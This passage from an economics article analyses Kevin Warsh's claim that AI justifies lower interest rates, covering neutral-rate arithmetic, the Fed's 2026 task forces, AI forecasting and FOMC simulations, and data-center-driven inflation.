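planned growth of spending = σ × (r − ρ)

If σ is 1, ρ is 0.5 and the interest rate is 2 percent, households plan for growth of 1.5 percent a year. When the economy also grows by 1.5 percent, the plans fit. Then AI raises expected growth to 2.5 percent. At the old interest rate, households bring forward some of their future income and try to buy more than the economy can yet produce. The plans fit again only when the rate reaches 3 percent:

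r* = 0.5 + 1.5/1 = 2 percent before, and r* = 0.5 + 2.5/1 = 3 percent after.

One extra percentage point of growth has added one point to the neutral rate. With σ = 2 it would add half a point, because people who readily postpone spending need a smaller rise in interest rates to do so, and with σ = 0.5 it would add two points. Most estimates put the actual level of r* nearer 1 percent, partly because the formula leaves out investors' demand for safe assets, but the change in r* matters more here than its level.

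In the earlier example, a permanent one-point rise in growth raises the neutral rate from 1 to 2 percent. While wages lag behind productivity and inflation is down to 2 percent, the Taylor rule gives 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 percent, half a point less than before. Once wages have caught up and inflation is back at 3 percent, it gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5 percent, a full point more than before. Warsh's conclusion therefore holds best for a modest, short-lived gain that nobody expected. He was predicting something close to the opposite, and told senators it was "the most disruptive moment in modern economic history".

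### Jefferson and Barr

Jefferson argued in his February speech that lasting increases in productivity growth were likely to raise the neutral rate, "at least temporarily", because consumers would save less and firms would invest more. He also warned that excitement about AI was already feeding a boom in data centers, so demand could push inflation up before any new supply arrived. He thought the policy rate, which the FOMC had cut to between 3.5 and 3.75 percent, was broadly in the range of estimates of the neutral rate. Cutting that rate by two or three percentage points would have strongly stimulated the economy while inflation was near 3 percent.

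Eleven days later Michael Barr, another Fed governor, went further in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026). He accepted that a lasting productivity boost would let wages and output grow more without inflation. But he set out the same two pressures on the neutral rate and said he had already raised his long-term estimate of that rate modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity. He also said AI investment could itself be inflationary in the short run, for example if data centers needed more electricity than the grid could deliver. He concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) pointed out that this view put the two officials at odds with the Trump administration and its nominee.

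Jefferson returned to the subject on 13 November 2026, when Warsh had been chairman for almost six months, in *New Technology, Old Questions* (2026). He said that AI could raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", while demand for investment was already adding to pressure on resources and prices (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026). He called the size and timing of the productivity gains uncertain. Six days later he told a conference in Brazil that any downward pressure on prices would come only "in the future" (Schneider, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, 2026). In Bangkok, Warsh had said much the same about the order of these effects.

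Hetzel reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, calling the assumption that an AI shock should bring lower rates "unwarranted". He wants the FOMC to watch for signs of strain, such as slower deliveries from suppliers, falling inventories and rising orders, and to raise the policy rate before inflation appears. If an AI boom produced those signs, his approach would mean higher rates.

### How large the effect might be

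How much r* rises depends on how much growth AI adds, and published estimates differ more than twentyfold. Kedia cites three. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add at most 0.66 percent in total over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used earlier waves of technology to estimate 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and Goldman Sachs has projected 1.5 points a year. Barr relies on a 2025 study by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, who estimated 0.3 to 0.9 points a year over the next decade.

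The table puts these figures into the formula. With σ = 1, the rise in r* equals the extra growth.

| Estimate | Extra growth a year, and rise in r* if σ = 1 (points) | Rise in r* if σ = 2 | Rise in r* if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.4 to 0.65 | 1.6 to 2.6 |
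| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |

These are rough figures. Acemoglu's estimate and the one Barr cites are for total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and equipment. Output per hour usually rises somewhat more because firms also add equipment. The formula also assumes that people expect the extra growth and that it lasts. Hetzel quotes Goldman Sachs analysts who expect AI to raise labor productivity by 15 percent in total. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.4 points a year. After those ten years, the extra growth would end, and so would its effect on r*.

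Barr cautions in a footnote that the benefits of older inventions are fading, so the economy may need AI just to keep productivity growing at its usual pace. In that case r* would not rise, but AI would not bring inflation below its usual path either, and the case for lower rates depends on it doing so.

Estimates of the neutral rate have gone up. The median FOMC participant put the long-run policy rate at 2.5 percent at the end of 2023 and 3 percent at the end of 2025, which implies a rise in r* from 0.5 to 1 percent. AI is only one possible cause. In a paper that Brookings published in August 2026, Jens Christensen and Glenn Rudebusch examine news about government finances and monetary policy as alternatives.

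### What could hold the neutral rate down

One good reply from defenders of lower rates is that the formula treats the country as a single household that earns all the gains and plans to spend them, while much of the money may go to people who already have more than they spend. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* discusses scenarios in which workers' share of national income falls several points further by 2030 if AI advances rapidly than if it advances slowly. Suppose 3 percent of national income moves from workers who save 5 percent of their income to shareholders who save 40 percent. Total saving then rises by 3 × 0.35, or about 1 percent of national income, which pushes the neutral rate down.

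That is a large amount, but the demand for funds may be larger. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was 200 billion dollars in 2024 and could approach a trillion by 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). The increase would be more than 2 percent of US output. Shareholders also spend more when their shares rise, as Greenspan noted in 1998.

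Fear of losing work to AI is another reason to save. A programmer who thinks AI may take her job next year has little reason to borrow against future income, even if the country as a whole will be richer. If enough people cut back for this reason, the Fed needs lower rates to keep demand from falling short. This may be the most plausible way for AI to reduce the neutral rate, at least for a time, but it is far from the future Warsh described in the Journal, with higher take-home pay for American workers.

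Even if AI did cause job losses, they might not justify rate cuts. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, argued in February 2026 that higher unemployment during a productivity boom may not mean that the economy has slack. In *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel*, she said monetary policy might then be unable to reduce unemployment without adding to inflation. An accountant whose work AI has taken over needs a new occupation, which lower interest rates do not provide. Hetzel compares the situation with the pandemic, when the Fed treated workers idled by closed restaurants as a sign of weak demand and helped set off the inflation of 2022.

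Minneapolis Fed economists offer the most direct evidence that AI has had only a small effect on the neutral interest rate (r*) so far. Alisdair McKay notes that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of output since 2018, because declines in housing and other construction have offset a jump in spending on computers. Cristina Arellano adds that technology accounts for about 15 percent of US output but only 7 percent of US consumption. Since the neutral rate depends on consumption growth, a boom concentrated in technology may move it less than one would expect from the headline figures.

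The neutral rate may have risen even though total investment has been flat. Interest rates were already high enough to hold back home building. If the neutral rate had risen and the Fed had kept pace, total investment would be about the same as it is now, with data centers replacing houses. The Minneapolis Fed warns that if rates fell and housing recovered, total investment could jump and push rates up again. Arellano herself thinks that AI raises the neutral rate in the short and medium run.

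The replies are therefore mostly arguments for a smaller increase in the neutral rate. For the rate to fall, extra saving by wealthy people and people worried about the future would have to exceed the total of new investment and extra spending by people who feel richer. That could happen, particularly after a collapse in AI share prices, but Warsh did not base his case on it.

### The president's wishes

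Many people suspected that Warsh had decided on lower rates first and found the AI argument afterwards. He had been known for worrying about inflation. He resigned from the Fed's board in 2011, partly because he was uneasy about its bond purchases, and later criticized Powell for keeping monetary policy too loose after the pandemic. According to an opinion column in The Washington Times (2026), he turned towards lower rates in 2025, "as he emerged as a candidate" to succeed Powell. In his Journal article, he credited Trump's policies with much of the country's economic strength and called the Fed one of the main obstacles to more. At the hearing, Blunt Rochester said she did not want to see AI used as an excuse.

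Kedia supports most of Warsh's plans for the Fed but thinks the AI argument doesn't fit with them. Warsh wants a narrower mandate, fewer bonds and less forward guidance, all of which limit officials' discretion, while cutting rates because of a forecast about AI expands it. Kedia would prefer the Fed to publish a formula and follow it, so that rates would fall automatically if AI lowered inflation. But any such formula needs a value for r*, the neutral rate. If AI had raised the true neutral rate from 1 to 2 percent and the formula still used 1, it would set the policy rate one percentage point too low.

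Warsh answered the suspicion in his opening statement. He called independence in monetary policy "essential" and said he was committed to keeping it strict. He did not think presidents or senators threatened it by stating their views on interest rates, since central bankers had to be strong enough to listen and decide for themselves. He told the committee that "Fed independence is largely up to the Fed" and that the best way to protect it was to keep inflation low. He said the Fed was entitled to less independence in other areas, such as bank regulation and international finance.

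This answers the charge that he would take orders, but no promise can rule out the possibility that a nominee has come to believe what the president wants to hear. The timing is also consistent with an honest change of mind, because AI improved greatly in 2025 and Warsh had known people in Silicon Valley since his student days. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. His motive doesn't affect whether faster growth raises the neutral rate, and his critics have the better argument on that question.

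In early 2026, many investors were convinced that Warsh would press for aggressive rate cuts whatever the data showed, according to a market economist whom Hetzel quotes. Kedia doubted that such pressure would matter much, because new members tend to adapt to the committee. Trump had put Stephen Miran on the Fed's board in September 2025. Miran voted for lower rates at every meeting but did not win over the other eleven voters, and by May he was softening his position. Four months after Warsh took the oath, the FOMC raised the policy rate.

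## June to August 2026: the task forces and the Jackson Hole speech

As chairman, Warsh was slower to call AI a reason for lower interest rates. At his first press conference, on 17 June 2026, Steve Liesman of CNBC asked whether he still believed AI justified lower rates. Warsh said AI was perhaps as important a change as any in his adult lifetime, and that the United States would come out ahead in the long run. But he left questions of "timing, scale, speed" to a task force, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026).

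Warsh had announced five task forces a few minutes earlier, after a meeting at which the FOMC left the policy rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent. He answered several other questions that afternoon, including one from Nick Timiraos about whether AI was adding more to demand or to supply, by saying he had a task force for that.

### Five task forces

The Federal Reserve (2026) named three outside leaders for each group on 9 July.

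| Task force | What it examines | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | How the Fed explains its deliberations and decisions | Peter Fisher (University of Washington), Arminio Fraga (former head of Brazil's central bank), Mervyn King (former governor of the Bank of England) |
| Balance sheet | Costs and benefits of the Fed's large bond holdings | Karen Dynan (Harvard), Raghuram Rajan (Chicago; former governor of India's central bank), Jeremy Stein (Harvard; former Fed governor) |
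| Data | Better and faster information about the economy | Raj Chetty (Harvard), Doug McMillon (former chief executive of Walmart), Kevin Murphy (Chicago) |
| Productivity and jobs | Economic effects of AI and other new technologies | Marc Andreessen (technology investor), Charles Jones (Stanford, on leave at the AI company Anthropic), Asha Sharma (Microsoft) |
| Inflation frameworks | What drives inflation and how the Fed should respond | Greg Mankiw (Harvard), Thomas Sargent (New York University), William White (C.D. Howe Institute) |

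Warsh expected the groups to share initial views in the autumn and mostly finish by the end of the year. Fed staff support them, and their findings go to the FOMC, which can reject them. "We're not outsourcing decisions to anybody," he said. He also ruled out reconsidering the 2 percent inflation target until the Fed has shown that it can reach it, which for now excludes the lower target Kedia had suggested.

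Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* (2026) calls this the most consequential review of US monetary policy since at least 2012, when the FOMC adopted a formal inflation target. *Les cinq travaux de Warsh* (2026), from the French research institute OFCE, describes the groups as a way to rebuild the foundations on which the Fed's staff work. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026) points out that the Fed's recent reviews relied more on its own people. How much will change is less certain, because the biggest proposals would probably still need the approval of Warsh's colleagues, and the Fed has usually made fundamental changes only with broad agreement. Rugaber's *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (2026) reports that Fed-watchers saw the groups as a sign that Warsh wanted to persuade other officials rather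 than overrule them.

The productivity group drew the most criticism, because all three of its leaders have financial ties to the AI industry. At a Senate hearing on 15 July, Tina Smith, a Democrat, asked who would speak for working people. Warsh called it a fair question and said the group would hear from people affected by AI, but he denied that its leaders lacked credibility, according to FedScoop's *Fed won't outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026). A *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026) from six other Democratic senators then asked him to add members without such ties. The senators argued that a panel drawn entirely from one industry could not have the "family fight" that Warsh had said each group should be able to have.

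People who profit from AI may well overestimate how soon it will benefit everyone else. Jones is a partial exception, because his earlier research with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones showed how growth can stay modest even when machines take over most tasks, since the few that remain hard to automate hold back the rest. He gives the group a serious account of why AI's benefits might come slowly, but he does not represent workers. The group held a conference in San Francisco in November.

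### The data group

The data group's work is closest to Warsh's October claim. Chetty is known for using huge data sets to follow families' incomes over decades, and in 2020 his research team built a public tracker of spending and employment from private companies' records. McMillon ran Walmart, which has same-day records of what millions of shoppers pay.

In June Warsh complained that most official figures come from "old-fashioned survey methods", which draw too few responses and use questions better suited to an earlier generation. He said chief executives run their businesses on real-time information that is rarely revised, while the Fed waits for a monthly jobs figure that may become useful only "on its third revision". He called such data an echo of history. He also wanted techniques "far more refined" than dividing prices into core and noncore.

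When asked whether he meant to overhaul the national accounts, Warsh said no, because the Fed owes deference to the agencies that compile them. The group could still recommend improvements. He then said he wanted to combine private companies' best practices with "new analytical tools made possible by AI" to get better real-time information. This was an early form of the claim he made in Bangkok four months later.

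The comparison with chief executives is weaker than it sounds. A retailer's sales figures need little revision because it only has to count its own sales. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has to estimate figures for firms that answered late, did not answer or opened last month. Anyone who used company records to estimate national employment or inflation would also have to estimate figures for missing firms and revise them later. Walmart's sales data also show little about services, which account for about two thirds of consumer spending.

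Faster data would also have done little to prevent the Fed's worst recent mistake, because officials in 2021 knew that inflation was high but expected it to fall by itself. Deciding which price increases will last is closer to the inflation group's job, and Warsh said the two groups would overlap on how to measure inflation. Sargent, one of the inflation group's leaders, shared a Nobel Prize for work on separating cause from effect in economic data, which forecasting programs like BISTRO cannot do.

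### Sintra

As chairman, Warsh first met the other leading central bankers at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, which ended on 1 July. He said of AI that "we are in the first to second inning of this revolution", according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). He also asked who could have known, when the internet was born, that it would create a million and a half jobs for Uber drivers.

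The Uber example shows why job losses from a new technology are easier to foresee than the jobs it creates. It is less useful to a central bank, because Uber began about two decades after the web and monetary policy works over one or two years. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, raised a more immediate concern at the forum, saying that AI would affect financial stability whether it did better or worse than expected.

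Warsh shared a panel with Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England and Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada. Most policymakers there thought it would be risky to cut rates in anticipation of productivity gains, according to The Next Web's *AI's hopes and fears take over the world's big central-bank gathering* (2026). Warsh said that inflation was still too high but that "inflation risks have come down", as Semafor's *Warsh keeps his interest rate cards close* (2026) reports. Two weeks later, he told senators that his colleagues' disagreement over AI and inflation was "one of the good family fights", according to Axios.

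### AI as a factor of production

At the Jackson Hole conference on 28 August, Warsh said more about what the Fed needed to learn. He called AI "a new variable—potentially a new factor of production" and asked a series of questions about it, none of which he answered.

A factor of production is an input to making goods and services, traditionally labor or capital such as buildings and machines. Economists often describe output with a formula like

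output = A × capital^0.35 × labor^0.65,

where A stands for technology and everything else that makes the inputs more productive. If owners and workers are paid what their inputs add, the exponents are also their shares of income, here 35 and 65 percent. Most economists would treat AI as a rise in A or as one more kind of capital. A separate factor would have its own term. Warsh spoke of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. With invented exponents, the formula might become

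output = A × capital^0.35 × labor^0.60 × tokens^0.05.

If token use doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by about 3.5 percent. Workers' share of income is 60 percent instead of 65, but each hour of work produces more, so wages can still rise.

Warsh asked whether tokens would be "complementary or competitive to labor". In the formula they are complementary, since every extra token makes workers more valuable. A lawyer who can use them to search a thousand contracts in a minute, for example, may earn more. But if tokens can do the whole job, they belong inside the labor term, added to hours worked. An employer who can buy tokens that do an hour's worth of contract review for $12 has no reason to pay a person more than that. Both will happen in some occupations, and the effect on the Fed's employment goal depends on which is more common.

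Warsh also asked whether the next generation of models would need even more capital or would help find ways to use less. Spending on data centers is one of the main reasons to expect a higher neutral rate, so building AI with less capital would weaken the case for one.

His last questions were about the price of tokens and who would profit. He cited reports that the two leading AI companies were selling tokens at a rate of more than 100 billion dollars a year, over six times as much as a year earlier. He wondered whether customers would keep paying more for the best models while the price of older ones fell to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more token. If most token prices fell that far, the gains would go largely to the businesses that use AI and to their customers, and inflation would be lower for a time. If AI companies, chipmakers and energy producers kept the gains, their profits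 and share prices would rise first. Their shareholders would then spend more, an effect that worried Greenspan in 1998.

Warsh said that the task forces would help the Fed think through these matters, but that their recommendations would have "no bearing on decisions we make in the current policy conjuncture". In the spring he had wanted the Fed to act on AI's productivity gains before official data confirmed them. By late August he was treating those gains as a subject for research and basing interest rate decisions on current inflation.

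### "Still just an aspiration"

In the same speech, Warsh promised to build "more reliable models and more robust rules", but acknowledged that "accuracy in economic forecasting is still just an aspiration". Seven weeks later, in Bangkok, he predicted that estimating underlying inflation would soon become much easier.

The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. In August he was describing the present, while in October he was describing a future he thought was close. He also said in August that the Fed could not rely on a simple formula like the Taylor rule, "at least not yet", because knowledge of the economy was too imprecise. Reading the current trend accurately is a more modest aim than forecasting accurately.

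His reasons are harder to reconcile. In August he urged modesty because geopolitics, supply chains and technology were changing so fast. Better software does not slow these changes, and AI is one of them. To support the October prediction, he would need evidence that AI assesses inflation well when the economy is changing, and the live tests with language models the previous winter produced little. Some of his advisers would probably prefer the August position. King and the economist John Kay wrote *Radical Uncertainty*, a book about decisions for which nobody can calculate reliable probabilities, and Warsh cited it in the speech.

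### From a forecast to a vote

A better estimate of inflation matters only if it changes what the FOMC does. Correcting the estimate of underlying inflation by 0.5 percentage points changes the policy rate that the Taylor rule prescribes by 0.75 points, or three quarter-point moves. But the Fed's estimates of the rule's other inputs, the output gap and the neutral rate, can also be wrong. The table uses round numbers for typical errors, which if anything understate the errors in those two estimates.

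| Input | Typical error (points) | Effect on the policy rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying inflation | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Output gap | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neutral rate | 1 | 1 |

If the three errors are unrelated, they sometimes cancel out, and the typical error in the policy rate is

√(0.75² + 0.5² + 1²) = 1.35 points.

An AI system that halved the error in inflation would reduce this to 1.18 points. One that eliminated the error in inflation would reduce it to 1.12, an improvement of only 17 percent. The real gain could be somewhat larger because economists use inflation to estimate the other two quantities, so knowing inflation more accurately would gradually improve those estimates too. Warsh made a related point at Jackson Hole when he said that the Fed observes economic activity directly but can only infer supply.

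He also set a test for policy that does not require a formula. The FOMC must be confident that underlying inflation is moving towards its goal "clearly and at sufficient speed", and otherwise it has work to do. This test depends heavily on precision. Suppose that the estimate falls from 3.0 to 2.8 percent in six months. If each estimate is typically off by 0.4 points, the change between them is typically off by

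√(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57 points,

almost three times the measured fall, so officials cannot tell whether inflation is falling at all. With errors of 0.1 points, the figure is 0.14, and the fall is probably real. Under Warsh's standard, the first case calls for more tightening and the second may allow a pause. This is the best argument for his October claim, because it gives a precise tool an obvious use. But the tool would have to cut errors by three quarters, and the random forest that did so well in the study by Medeiros and colleagues cut forecast errors by about 16 percent.

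Officials can also share a forecast and still disagree. Of the 18 who submitted projections for the policy rate in June, half wanted it higher by the end of the year and half wanted it the same or lower. Warsh said there was a range of views on first- and second-round effects, meaning the direct effect of higher oil prices and the price rises that follow when other businesses pass on their costs. An AI system that could reliably predict second-round effects would have helped with that dispute, but officials would still have had to decide how much unemployment to risk to bring inflation down a year sooner.

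### Forward guidance and the hall of mirrors

The FOMC dropped forward guidance from its statement at Warsh's first meeting. Warsh declined to submit his own projections but encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting theirs. At Jackson Hole he said that forward guidance had been essential in the financial crisis but had "overstayed its welcome". If officials half-promise a path for interest rates, they find it harder to change course, and households and investors who trusted the promise may be unprepared when the path changes. He cited a study by Eric Engstrom (2026), who found that investors and forecasters move away from the Fed's old projections too slowly and make predictable errors as a result.

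Other central bankers have had similar doubts about forward guidance. In Sintra, Warsh said he had found "common cause" with his European, British and Canadian counterparts, according to Semafor's *Warsh joins other central bankers in opposing forward guidance* (2026). Central Banking's *Lagarde 'regrets' forward guidance and Warsh plans 'family fight'* reports that Lagarde said she regretted the practice.

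Warsh's more interesting argument concerns what economists call the hall of mirrors. He considers market prices perhaps the most important information a central bank has, but they are worth little to the Fed if traders are only repeating what the Fed told them. Suppose that traders' own research points to inflation of 3.5 percent, while the Fed forecasts 2.5. If traders ignore the Fed, bond prices imply 3.5 percent, and officials learn that they may be wrong. If traders give the Fed's forecast a weight of 80 percent, bond prices imply

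0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2.7 percent.

Officials who check their forecast against the market then find it nearly confirmed, mostly by their own number.

Shared AI models could produce the same result without any guidance. Imagine ten traders whose inflation forecasts are each typically off by one point. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the ten is typically off by only 1/√10, or 0.32 points, which is why market prices can be better informed than any one trader. If all ten rely entirely on the same AI model, the average is off by a full point. If half the variance of each error comes from the shared model, it is off by

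√(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 0.74 points.

If Fed staff use that model too, its mistakes will appear in both the Fed's forecast and the market's, and each forecast will seem to confirm the other. Language models also read what the Fed publishes. GPT-5 did so in the live test by Zhao and colleagues before it raised its inflation estimate.

Competition limits the problem because traders make money by noticing what others have missed, and many have private data. But at Sintra, Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that trading algorithms can coordinate to manipulate prices, creating bubbles that end in crashes.

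If the Fed says less, traders may become more interested in software that predicts its decisions. *FedSight AI* (2025) describes a system in which several language models study economic data and the Fed's regional reports, debate, and vote to predict the policy rate. The system correctly predicted 93.75 percent of recent decisions. If traders rely on such systems, bond prices will reflect the Fed's past behavior even when its officials say nothing.

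In a letter on 15 July, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to Warsh's silence. She wrote that imperfect forecasts are no reason for a chairman to hide his views, and that his refusal to share them invited the suspicion that he feared contradicting Trump. She also asked whether it was fair to leave his colleagues to bear more of the public accountability.

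Warsh has a good case against promising a path for interest rates. His case against publishing an inflation forecast is weaker, because a forecast does not commit the Fed to anything. He could answer that traders would give even a plain forecast too much weight. But the only way to find out whether AI has improved officials' judgement, as Warsh expects it to, is to compare their predictions with what happened, and he is not putting his own predictions on record.

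### Simulating the FOMC

Economists have also used language models to imitate the committee. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) gave each FOMC member a software counterpart based on the member's biography, speeches and past positions. They supplied the counterparts with the economic data available at the time and had them settle on a policy rate. In GW Columbian College of Arts and Sciences' *Faux Fed, Real Stakes*, Tara Sinclair, an economist at George Washington University, compares the system to a flight simulator because she can't try out scenarios on the real committee.

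Kazinnik and Sinclair tested it on 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. Its predicted rate was off by 0.083 percentage points on average, and it correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change 91 percent of the time. It was about as accurate for meetings after the end of the model's training data, which is evidence against leakage. There can't have been many such meetings, though, since only eight are scheduled a year.

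The result is good, but the Fed left rates alone at about two thirds of its meetings in that period, so always predicting no change would have been right about two thirds of the time. Interest-rate futures usually reflect the decision at least a day in advance, because officials have signaled it. Some of the simulation's success may come from the same signals. Warsh wants to reduce them, so meetings under his chairmanship will be a harder test.

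In an earlier version, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) simulated the meeting of July 2025, when the policy rate was 4.25 to 4.5 percent. The characters chose 4.42 percent on average. When the researchers added political pressure, the average fell only to 4.38 percent, but dissent became more common. They concluded that the Fed is "only partially insulated from politics", as the Reuters reporter Leika Kihara notes. The simulation is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. Language models learn from newspapers and commentary how officials under pressure are supposed to behave, and the characters may have just reproduced that behavior.

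Such a system also predicts what the FOMC would do, which can differ from what the committee should do. For the 2021 meetings, the simulation scored well if it kept interest rates near zero while inflation rose, so a central bank that used it to set rates would repeat its own mistakes. The simulation could still help officials see how a proposal might divide them, or show an outsider how the Fed is likely to react to bad news.

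### Responsibility for AI-based advice

Kihara writes that few central banks may be ready to let AI set interest rates, though more of them use it to streamline their work. Under current law, the members of the FOMC vote on rates and are responsible for them. Warsh told senators in July, "We're the ones that have the dual mandate." At Jackson Hole he said the Fed should answer for its results, which he called the only true test of its credibility.

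Congress cannot reliably judge a single decision by its results, because inflation responds slowly and a war or a good harvest can make a bad forecast look right. It also needs to know why officials acted as they did. Outsiders can download the FRB/US equations and change an assumption, and when staff adjust a forecast by hand, somebody can explain the reason. A language model can also produce a fluent explanation, but that explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the number. Tobias Adrian, a senior IMF official, raised this problem in Sintra about banks that let AI decide on loans. Supervisors then have to assess these systems, although they are "a little bit black box".

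A commercial model adds practical difficulties because its developer may keep the training data secret and withdraw the model after a year or two. The Fed releases its staff forecasts after about five years, and by then people outside the company might be unable to run the model again to see how a different oil price would have changed its forecast. The Fed could avoid this by training and storing its own model, but that model would probably be less capable.

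In 2011 the Fed told the banks it supervises to have people who had not built a model check its assumptions and compare its predictions with outcomes. Fed staff could make that comparison even for a model whose workings they can't see, if they saved each forecast before the result was known and set it beside one from a simple trend model. They would have useful evidence about estimates of next month's inflation within a few years. Evidence about forecasts two years ahead would take much longer, and the FOMC would have to decide how far to trust the model in the meantime.

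## September to December 2026: AI spending, inflation and higher rates

In November 2025 Warsh predicted that AI would slow inflation. In September 2026, while the task forces studied AI's future, the FOMC, which he now chaired, raised its policy rate for the first time since 2023. Fed staff listed the rush to build data centers among the causes of high inflation. AI can lower costs only after companies have learned to use it well, but data centers push prices up while they are still being built, because construction takes chips, copper, electricity and electricians away from other buyers.

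### From data centers to the price of a laptop

*Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on course to invest about 720 billion dollars in 2026, mostly in data centers. At Jackson Hole, Warsh said that investment in equipment and intangibles, such as software, had grown by about 9 percent over four quarters, the fastest pace since 2021. He attributed more than half of the year's growth in capital spending to AI.

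Memory chips are the clearest example of this spending affecting households. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, explains that AI systems need high-bandwidth memory, which is made from silicon wafers that would otherwise become ordinary memory for phones and computers. Micron and SK hynix are building new factories, but these will open only in 2027 and 2028. Until then, other buyers are limited to the memory that data centers don't buy.

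Suppose that the data centers' share of memory production rises from 20 to 40 percent. Everyone else has to manage with 60 units instead of 80. If a 10 percent price rise makes these buyers cut their purchases by only about 3 percent, the price has to climb to

(60/80)^(−1/0.3) = 2.6 times

its old level before they give up a quarter of what they used to buy. A manufacturer that paid 60 dollars for the memory in a 1,000-dollar laptop now pays 156 dollars, and has to charge almost 10 percent more to earn the same profit.

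Rugaber reports that economists at JPMorgan Chase estimated some memory chips would cost up to 400 percent more at the end of 2026 than in 2024. In June, Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent, and one MacBook went from $1,699 to $1,999. By late October, according to Levin, prices of personal computers and related equipment had risen 9.7 percent in a year.

Supplies of copper and electricity are also slow to grow, because mines and power plants take even longer to build than chip factories. Data centers take up a growing share of new generating capacity, so families pay more for electricity whether or not they use AI.

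AI also raises spending indirectly, through the wages of workers who wire data centers and, as in the late 1990s, through rising share prices. According to Newsquawk's (2026) summary of the minutes, most FOMC participants at the June meeting cited stock market gains and tax refunds when discussing household spending. Most also thought strong AI investment was helping the economy grow faster than potential output.

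Businesses could also borrow easily. In August Warsh reported that companies were borrowing at rates unusually close to the government's, and that banks' lending standards for businesses were looser than usual. Profits at large listed companies had grown by more than 20 percent in a year. Housing and farming were under strain, but he said he would be "hard pressed" to call overall financial conditions restrictive.

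### When dearer phones become inflation

A rise in the price of phones and computers is not yet general inflation. If a household spends 5 dollars out of every 100 on electronics and their price rises 12 percent, the same devices cost 5.60 dollars, leaving 94.40 dollars for everything else instead of 95. Restaurants and clothes shops lose a little business, which gives them a reason to keep their own prices down. Measured inflation is up to 0.6 percentage points higher for a year, then drops back because electronics prices have stopped rising, even if they never fall.

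If the household's income also rises to 103 dollars, it can buy the devices without cutting back elsewhere, and restaurants can raise their prices too. A boom that raises incomes and share prices as well as chip prices is therefore riskier than a chip shortage alone. Price increases can also spread through second-round effects, for example when a delivery company passes on the higher cost of computers and power. Inflation can then outlast the shortage if firms and workers build it into their prices and pay claims.

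Officials and private economists disagreed in October about how far this had gone. *AI投资热潮正给通胀加压* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution to core PCE inflation at about 0.45 percentage points. The bank expected it to reach 0.5 points at the end of 2026 and shrink to 0.1 points by the end of 2027. In the same week, Goolsbee, of the Chicago Fed, told Semafor he was worried that rising data center costs could spread to unrelated industries and that inflation would start to look like the result of too much demand overall.

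Goldman's figure includes about 0.2 points from software and accessories, most of which the bank thinks is measurement error. Software companies have been adding AI features and raising their prices. If a subscription goes from 10 to 13 dollars and the new features are worth 2 dollars to the customer, the true price has risen by 10 percent, but a price index that ignores the features shows a rise of 30 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Fed economists, also says that the rise in software prices may partly reflect AI features. If most of the software increase is an error, the real contribution of AI is nearer to 0.3 points.

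The rest of Goldman's estimate is roughly 0.15 points from consumer electronics over the coming year, 0.05 to 0.1 from electricity and 0.05 from industrial metals. The bank looked for faster wage growth among construction workers in the states with the most data center building and found none. This is evidence against Goolsbee's fear, since those workers' wages should be among the first to show overheating. But falling home construction may have freed enough electricians and carpenters to hide any overheating.

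### AI compared with oil and tariffs

According to the Federal Reserve's minutes for July, PCE inflation was 4.1 percent in May, or 3.4 percent without food and energy. The Fed's staff attributed the increase since the previous year to tariffs, higher costs for energy and other inputs because of the war in the Middle East, and demand from the AI buildout.

Oil mattered most for the inflation figures that most people see. Energy accounted for about one percentage point of August's 3.4 percent CPI inflation. In September the rate rose to 3.7 percent, its highest in four months, mainly because gasoline prices had risen again, ABC News reported.

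AI accounted for a larger share of core inflation. Neil Mehrotra and Michael Waugh, economists at the Minneapolis Fed, separated its effect from that of tariffs in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived* (Mehrotra 2026). Core PCE inflation was 3.3 percent in July. They compared price increases across goods with the tariffs on each and attributed 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of that to tariffs.

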